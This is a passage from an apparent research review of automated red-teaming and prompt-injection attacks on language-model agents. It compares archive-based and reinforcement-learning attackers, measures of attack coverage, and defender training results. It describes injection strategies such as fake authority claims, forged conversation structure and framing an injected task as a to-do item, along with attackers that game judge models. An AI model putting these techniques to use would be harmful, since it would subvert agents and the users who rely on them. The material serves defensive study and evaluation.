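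The filter doesn't remove fluent texts that the judge scores wrongly. If many harmless requests get middling scores, a proportional attacker will generate them often, however stable its training is. Kwon and colleagues checked their finished attacks with a second judge and got an ASR of 94% and 107 groups. Errors specific to one judge therefore don't explain most of the result, though both judges could make the same mistake.

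Even this attacker doesn't cover every kind of harm. Its attacks fall into seven of the judge's harm categories. They concentrate heavily on violent crime, and none involve sexual crime.

### Keeping the best attack in every cell

An archive makes such gaps visible. Someone defines a grid, for example of risk types and attack styles, and the search keeps the best attack it finds for each cell. If each of the toy defender's four kinds of attack had its own cell, the archive would end up with one attack of each kind. If the second and third kinds shared a cell, the archive would keep only the second.

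*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) introduced the idea to red teaming, with ten risk types and ten styles. It used an ordinary language model, Llama 2 70B, to rewrite existing attacks in a loop, without training an attacker.

1. The search picks an attack from the archive at random, and a different cell to fill, favouring cells whose current attacks are weak.
2. The language model rewrites the attack twice, first for the new risk type and then for the new style.
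3. The search discards the result if its wording is too close to the original.
4. The defender answers the new attack, and a judge compares that answer with the answer to the cell's current attack. The attack behind the more harmful answer keeps the cell.

Moving attacks between cells lets a trick that worked for one risk help with another. After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the 100 attacks in the archive worked on Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B.

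The grid alone didn't guarantee variety. Without the check in step 3, 99% of the attacks worked, but their self-BLEU rose from 0.42 to 0.79 because the search copied effective attacks into many cells with few changes. An attack in the role-play column also need not use role-play, because the loop never checks that an attack belongs in its cell. Samvelyan and colleagues left out that check because a classifier could make mistakes. *RainbowPlus* (2025) keeps several good attacks per cell, including ones that would be discarded if each cell held only one.

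### Trained specialists

Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, combine an archive with trained attackers. Their grid has 14 risk types and 11 styles, or 154 cells, and four attackers divide the styles among themselves. At each step, an attacker receives a cell and tries to write an attack for it. The reward is a product:

reward = success × probability of the right risk type × probability of the right style

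Two judges supply these probabilities, so an attack that works but belongs in another cell receives little reward. The system trains the attackers as GFlowNets and divides their store of old attacks by cell, which prevents one successful kind from filling it. Every 400 steps, the system reassigns each style to an attacker that tends to write it.

The table shows the share of cells that each method filled.

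| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Teaming | 40% | 66% | 46% |
| Success with a KL penalty | 58% | 58% | 68% |
| GFlowNet | 74% | 75% | 80% |
| Supervised learning with a cell as instruction | 75% | 83% | 82% |
| Trained specialists | 96% | 98% | 98% |

The method in the fourth row uses no reinforcement learning, yet it matches or beats the ordinary GFlowNet, so much of the gain comes from telling the attacker which cell to fill. The number of specialist attackers matters less, since two filled 96% of the cells on Gemma and eight filled 98%.

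A filled cell may not contain a working attack. With empty cells counted as zero, the judge's score for the best attack in each cell averaged between 0.61 and 0.85, depending on the defender. The comparison also favours the specialists, because they trained on the same grid and judges used to measure the result. Wang, Xue and colleagues had another model relabel the styles, but didn't recheck whether the attacks had succeeded. After relabelling, the specialists' total score fell by between 2% and 10% but stayed well ahead.

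That check would be useful, because keeping the highest score in each cell also keeps the judge's worst mistakes. Suppose the judge wrongly passes 3% of failed attacks. After 20 independent failed attempts in a cell, there is a 46% chance that it holds a false success, and a real attack found later has to score higher to replace it. In a test of requests for help with cyberattacks, an automated judge passed every attack in Samvelyan and colleagues' archives for four models, while human experts accepted 80% to 94% of them.

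The other drawback is that an archive can show gaps only in the grid its designers defined. None of the 11 styles is a cipher, although most of the jailbreaks in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* used one. The style judge has to choose from its list, so it would label a cipher as another style, perhaps misspellings. Each cell holds only one attack, so the cipher would stay in the archive only if it beat the best misspelled request, and the finished grid would look just as full without it.

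## Does a higher success rate mean wider coverage or a safer defender?

A filled grid can hide a missing strategy, and other measures of coverage have similar blind spots. Ideally, coverage would be a fraction:

coverage = ways of failing that the attacker has found / all the ways the defender can fail

Coverage is the share of a defender's failures that the attacker has found. Testers can estimate how many distinct failures the attacker has found by sorting its successful attacks, but nobody knows the total, because it includes failures that no one has found yet.

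The unknown failures matter because an adversary needs only one of them. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *AutoPI*, write this as an inequality. Let R(c) be the share of scenarios in which the defender holds out against the best attacker that uses only class c of attacks. If C is the set of all classes and a test covers only the classes in S, then

min over S of R(c) ≥ min over C of R(c)

A test that leaves out the weakest class therefore makes the defender look safer than it is. Even a test that includes a class may explore it poorly. Damianakis and Psounis cite a Google DeepMind test in which Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios. When the attacker had to use one technique, faking the structure of the conversation, the model resisted in only 36%.

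### What the usual measures miss

Word overlap is the cheapest substitute for coverage, but an attacker can look varied by this measure just by rewording one attack.

Embedding distance catches more paraphrases. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026) defines the most common version, the average distance over all pairs of n texts:

average distance = 2 / (n(n − 1)) × Σ dᵢⱼ

where dᵢⱼ is the distance between texts i and j, and the sum counts each pair once. An average can rank attackers in the wrong order. Suppose one attacker uses two strategies equally often, and attacks with different strategies are a distance of 1 apart. Another uses ten strategies equally often, but they are only 0.5 apart. If attacks that share a strategy are at distance 0, a large sample from the first attacker has an average distance of about 0.5, because half of all pairs mix the two strategies. The second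 attacker scores about 0.45, although it uses five times as many strategies.

The distance also depends on things other than strategy, such as length. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, the untrained attacker's shortest attacks were 0.24 to 0.26 apart, while its longest were 0.20 to 0.21 apart. Counting near-duplicates is no better, because it can miss a loss of diversity. By the end of training, the attackers in that paper had lost more than a third of their spread, but at most 21% of comparisons counted as near-duplicates. As Wang, Xue and colleagues point out, spreading out embeddings doesn't necessarily vary the style of attack or the type of harm.

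Counting strategies comes closer to what a developer wants to know, but someone has to supply the list. A plain count also ignores how often the attacker uses each strategy. *ASPIRE* (2026), a red-teaming system for agents, therefore reports the Gini-Simpson index, which is the chance that two randomly chosen successes belong to different categories:

index = 1 − Σ pₖ²

where pₖ is the share of successes in category k. An attacker that splits its successes 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% covers four categories, but its index is only 0.06. One that splits them evenly between two categories has an index of 0.5. The index shows that the first attacker mostly repeats itself, but barely registers its three rare finds, which might be the most useful ones.

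The remaining approach is to train a defender on the attacks and then test it against methods that the search never used. These held-out attacks may reveal an important strategy that the search missed, but only if they happen to use that strategy. The result also depends on how well the developer trained the defender.

### Successful attackers can cover less

Damianakis and Psounis compared several attackers by counting their strategies. Their taxonomy sorts prompt injections into 34 techniques by how the text misleads the model. Their own system, AutoPI, needs no training. In its broad mode, a language model writes an injection for each of 132 sub-techniques and then rewrites any that fail. In its narrow mode, the model keeps rewriting one strong, hand-written injection. They also compared PIMiner, which builds a library of strategies in advance, and the attacker from *Climbing the Hill*.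 Every attacker targeted an agent running on Qwen3.6-35B in AgentDojo.

| Attacker | Scenarios broken at equal computing cost | Techniques found in the longest runs | Average number of techniques in 98 successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Climbing the Hill* | 84% | 21 | 16.5 |
| AutoPI, narrow | 68% | 20 | 14.9 |
| PIMiner | 57% | 22 | 20.4 |
| AutoPI, broad | 43% | 31 | 22.9 |

The attacker with the lowest success rate found the most techniques. The last column makes the comparison fairer, since an attacker with more successes has more chances to find a rare technique. More than 99% of the successful attacks by *Climbing the Hill*'s attacker included a claim of authority. Damianakis and Psounis cite a similar result from *ASPIRE*, where a search that only refined known attacks succeeded 45.5% of the time and found 24 distinct vulnerabilities, while a search that only explored succeeded 40.0%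 of the time and found 81.

AutoPI has an advantage here because it writes its attacks from the same taxonomy used to measure them. Damianakis and Psounis checked for this by comparing embeddings, but the result depended on the encoder. AutoPI's broad mode had a slightly higher average distance than PIMiner with one encoder and a lower one with another. The technique count also favours attackers that combine several techniques in one text. On a smaller benchmark, PIMiner's attacks averaged 5.2 technique labels each and AutoPI's averaged 1.6. Eight successes covered 16.9 techniques for PIMiner and 8.8 for AutoPI. The experiment shows that a higher success rate doesn't always mean wider coverage, but the exact ranking is less certain.

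### Twice the broken tasks, but no safer defender

Developers care about coverage partly because they expect varied attacks to train safer defenders. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the simpler assumption that a more successful attacker provides better training data.

Two attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, were trained on 560 pairs of a user's task and an injected task. The tasks came from AgentDyn, a benchmark of simulated agent work such as shopping. Every successful attack during training was saved. Against a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 agent, PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75% of the pairs and produced 7,132 successful attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and produced 4,282. The gap was smaller against Llama 3.1 8B, where PISmith succeeded on 27.32% of the pairs and RL-Hammer on 25.18%.

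He and colleagues then trained the agents on each collection in two ways. Supervised learning trained an agent to act as it would have without the injection. Reinforcement learning rewarded it for completing the user's task without carrying out the injected one.

The test used 40 task pairs from AgentDojo on which simple attacks had already hijacked the undefended Qwen agent, and three attacks that had played no part in training. ChatInject is a fixed attack that imitates chat formatting. TAP and a genetic search rewrite their attacks in response to the agent's behaviour, with about 250 attempts per pair. The table shows how many of the 40 pairs the strongest of these attacks succeeded on.

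| Agent and training | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reinforcement learning | 11 (27.5%) | 19 (47.5%) |
| Qwen, supervised learning | 6 (15.0%) | 5 (12.5%) |
| Llama, reinforcement learning | 10 (25.0%) | 11 (27.5%) |
| Llama, supervised learning | 6 (15.0%) | 8 (20.0%) |

The top row looks dramatic, but 40 tasks are too few to measure the gap well. If we treat the two tests as independent, the standard error of the difference is

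√( 0.475 × 0.525 / 40 + 0.275 × 0.725 / 40 ) ≈ 0.106

A 95% confidence interval for the gap of 20 percentage points therefore runs from about −1 to +41.

Both defenders faced the same 40 tasks, so the strength of the evidence depends on how many tasks they both failed. If PISmith's defender failed the same 11 tasks as RL-Hammer's and eight others, chance alone would produce a result this one-sided less than 1% of the time. If the two defenders never failed the same task, chance would produce a split at least as uneven as 19 to 11 about 20% of the time. Neither calculation accounts for random variation between training runs, and each cell in the table reports only one defender.

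Over all four rows, the defenders trained on PISmith's attacks failed 43 times and those trained on RL-Hammer's failed 33 times. Eight of the ten extra failures come from the top row. He and colleagues conclude only that breaking more tasks doesn't guarantee a safer defender. The results are good evidence for that, but weak evidence that a more successful attacker makes the defender worse.

The agent's training method mattered at least as much as the attacker. With PISmith's attacks, switching the Qwen agent from reinforcement learning to supervised learning cut its failures from 19 to 5. Greater caution may partly explain why the agent trained on RL-Hammer's attacks had fewer failures in the top row than the one trained on PISmith's. It completed 53 of 97 ordinary tasks without an injection, while the PISmith-trained agent completed 59.

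### Rewarding attacks that known strategies don't explain

He et al. suspected that PISmith had reused a few strategies on more tasks. To test and correct this, they built PIPETTE-Red, an attacker that earns a reward for finding new strategies.

1. For each pair of tasks, the attacker writes six injections and tries them on an undefended agent that stays fixed.
2. A language model reads each successful injection and explains how it redirects the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. One injection can get several explanations.
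3. An encoder turns each explanation into a vector. An algorithm then looks for 32 vectors that can rebuild all the explanations, using only a few for each. These form the dictionary, and a language model writes a name and description for every entry.
4. For a new attack, the system finds the five entries that contribute most to rebuilding its explanation. Another language model rates from 1 to 5 how completely their descriptions explain the attack.
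5. A successful attack earns more if the dictionary explains it poorly.
6. Every 25 training steps, the system rebuilds the dictionary. It keeps the old explanations and adds those of new successes that the old dictionary explained poorly.

Step 3 solves a problem called sparse dictionary learning. If the columns of X are the explanation vectors, the columns of D are the dictionary entries and Γ holds the weights that combine them, the algorithm minimises

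½ ‖X − DΓ‖² + α‖Γ‖₁

The first term is the error in rebuilding the explanations. The second is the sum of the weights' absolute values, which pushes most of them to zero. One learned entry describes attacks that make the user's task look already finished. Another describes attacks that present the injected task as an item on a to-do list. The system can use both entries to describe an attack that does both, instead of forcing it into one category.

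The rating becomes an explainability score between 0 and 1, and the score determines the reward:

explainability = (rating − 1) / 4

coverage reward = success × (1 − explainability)

A successful attack that the dictionary explains fully gets a rating of 5 and no coverage reward. A successful attack with a rating of 2 gets a coverage reward of 0.75. A failed attack gets no coverage reward however new it is, so the attacker can't collect this reward by writing nonsense. Success has twice the weight of the coverage reward.

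The system normalises each reward separately within a group of attacks, which helps when all six succeed. GRPO with a success-only reward would learn nothing from such a group, but the coverage reward is still higher for the less familiar attacks.

Once a new strategy has been added to the growing dictionary, repeating it should earn almost no coverage reward. The weakness is that the reward relies on language models to identify new strategies, and He and colleagues haven't checked the grader against human labels. RL-Hammer's attackers had already got one language-model judge to rate near-copies as different.

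### The coverage curves

He et al. used the same score to compare the three attackers. Every 25 steps, they built a dictionary from all of an attacker's successes so far and measured how well it explained ChatInject's attacks, which none of the attackers had seen. A rising score would suggest that the attacker was still discovering strategies that other attacks use.

RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen and 0.35 on Llama. PISmith's score stopped rising or drifted down after the first two dictionaries. PIPETTE-Red's score later reached about 0.60 on Qwen and 0.77 on Llama.

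These curves support the suspicion about reused strategies, but the score doesn't measure coverage alone. Adding attacks to a collection can't remove a strategy from it, yet PISmith's score sometimes fell as its collection grew. He and colleagues suggest that repeated strategies came to dominate the dictionary, which holds only 32 entries. The test also uses a single family of attacks, and PIPETTE-Red was trained on a reward from the same scoring method.

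### Better attacks or better defender training?

PIPETTE also includes a new way of training the defender, so its final results combine the effects of two changes. To separate them, He and colleagues first trained agents on PIPETTE-Red's attacks with the same two standard methods as before. The last three columns show the share of 97 ordinary tasks that each agent completed when there was no attack. Before training, Qwen completed 61.9% and Llama 40.2%.

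| Agent and training | Hijacked tasks, PIPETTE-Red's attacks | Tasks completed, RL-Hammer's attacks | Tasks completed, PISmith's attacks | Tasks completed, PIPETTE-Red's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reinforcement learning | 8 of 40 (20.0%) | 54.6% | 60.8% | 59.8% |
| Qwen, supervised learning | 1 of 40 (2.5%) | 49.5% | 53.6% | 58.8% |
| Llama, reinforcement learning | 4 of 40 (10.0%) | 29.9% | 25.8% | 35.1% |
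| Llama, supervised learning | 2 of 40 (5.0%) | 15.5% | 16.5% | 29.9% |

Training on PIPETTE-Red's attacks produced the safest agent in every row, with 15 failures in total, compared with 33 for RL-Hammer's attacks and 43 for PISmith's. In three of the four rows, that agent also completed the largest number of ordinary tasks, so the safety gain there didn't come from giving up more often. These results are the paper's best evidence that PIPETTE-Red's collected attacks were better training material.

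It doesn't show that the coverage reward made them better. PIPETTE-Red also had the highest success rate in training, breaking 70.54% of the task pairs on Qwen and 41.07% on Llama, and it supplied the most attacks. It drew 12 task pairs at each of 250 steps, while the other two attackers drew four, so it visited each of the 560 pairs about 5.4 times on average, compared with about 1.8 times for the others. It also practised on simple attacks before reinforcement learning began. Any of these differences could have improved its collection, and He and colleagues report no run that removes only the coverage reward. In AdvGame's fixed-attacker ablation, a defender made most of its gains against an attacker that had never learned to jailbreak it, which is also a reason for caution.

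The new defender training adds two things to standard reinforcement learning. Before each action, the agent has to reason about whether the latest tool output contains an instruction, and whether its planned action serves the user's task. It also receives a reward for each token, or piece of text, that it writes:

token reward = log( probability if told to ignore the injection / probability if told to follow it )

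The reward is positive for a token that the agent would be more likely to write if it had been told about the injection and told to ignore it. This gives the agent more specific feedback than a single verdict on the whole task. He and colleagues tested each addition on Qwen with PIPETTE-Red's attacks.

| Defender training | Hijacked by ChatInject | User's task completed under attack | Ordinary tasks completed |
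|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.2% | 31.9% | 61.9% |
| Standard reinforcement learning | 3.6% | 45.5% | 59.8% |
| With reasoning checks | 2.4% | 56.9% | 60.8% |
| With reasoning checks and token rewards | 1.4% | 58.1% | 64.9% |

Standard training on these attacks had already stopped most of ChatInject's successes, and the additions mainly helped the agent complete the user's task. But ChatInject is a fixed attack, and the ablation doesn't include the two searches, so it's unknown how much the new training helps against a persistent attacker.

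The complete system did well against both searches. The genetic search, the stronger of the two, hijacked an undefended 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 agent on 70% of the 40 tasks and the trained version on 5%. The hijack rate fell from 92.5% to 10% for OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B and from 17.5% to 2.5% for Llama. The trained Qwen3.6 agent completed 92.8% of ordinary tasks, down from 93.8%, and 90% of users' tasks under the genetic search, down from 97.5%. These results show that the two parts work together, but not how much the attacker contributed.

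### A comparison with and without the diversity reward

In June 2026, the same team had run an experiment closer to the missing ablation. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker in RL-Hammer's setting with and without an earlier version of the dictionary reward. They divided each run into five phases of 50 steps and trained a fresh defender on the attacks from each phase. ChatInject was again the held-out attack. They also measured how well a fixed dictionary of earlier attacks explained each phase's attacks, so a falling score means more unfamiliar strategies.

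| | Explainability, first phase | Explainability, last phase | ChatInject's success, first phase | ChatInject's success, last phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the diversity reward | 0.797 | 0.860 | 20% | 25% |
| With the diversity reward | 0.777 | 0.659 | 50% | 20% |

With the diversity reward, the attacks became less familiar and the defenders much safer, whereas without it the attacks became more familiar and the defenders slightly less safe.

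The last defenders differ by only five points, much less than the trends suggest, and most of the 30-point improvement is due to a very poor first defender. The first defender trained without the reward was also as safe as the last one trained with it. With only one run of each kind, the different starting points could be due to chance, and a run that starts unusually badly has more room to improve. Each defender also saw only one phase's attacks, whereas a developer would normally train on all of them. The comparison is encouraging, but it doesn't establish how much the reward improves a finished defender.

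The June paper also includes a pilot study on the danger of narrow attacks. After a Qwen agent was trained on fixed attacks and RL-Hammer's, one unseen family of attacks hijacked it in 30.7% of cases, up from 25.7%, but with 420 cases that difference could easily be chance. Average attack success across the five tested families fell from 33.3% to 19.6%. However, RL-Hammer's attacks had concentrated on templates that match two of those families, so the lower average may overstate how well the agent would resist new kinds of attack.

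### Reading a claim that a model withstood thousands of attacks

Suppose a developer reports that a model withstood all 3,000 attacks in a test. If the attacks were independent, we could be 95% confident that such attacks succeed less than about 0.1% of the time. That bound applies only to further attacks from the same source. If all 3,000 use one strategy, they provide almost no information about how the model handles other strategies.

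In the *PIPETTE* tests, an earlier defence called SecOPD faced ten fixed attacks over two benchmarks. Only 23 of the 4,100 attempts on the Qwen3.6 agent succeeded (0.56%). The genetic search then hijacked the same agent on 12 of the 40 hard tasks. Both results are correct, but only the search could change its attack after each failure.

The number of attempts per goal matters too. An attack that succeeds 0.56% of the time has a 75% chance of succeeding at least once in 248 independent attempts, although real attempts on the same task aren't independent.

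A useful claim therefore includes how many strategies the attacks covered, who defined the list, how many attempts each goal received, whether the attacker could adapt to the finished model, and how many ordinary tasks the model still completes. He and colleagues acknowledge that PIPETTE's results depend on small attacking models, about 250 attempts per task and one round of training, and that a larger budget might raise the success rate. Their June defence faced a harder test in one respect, because three of the six adaptive attacks trained a new attacker against it for each pair of tasks. The genetic search was still the most successful of the six, hijacking the Qwen agent on 7.5% of the tasks.
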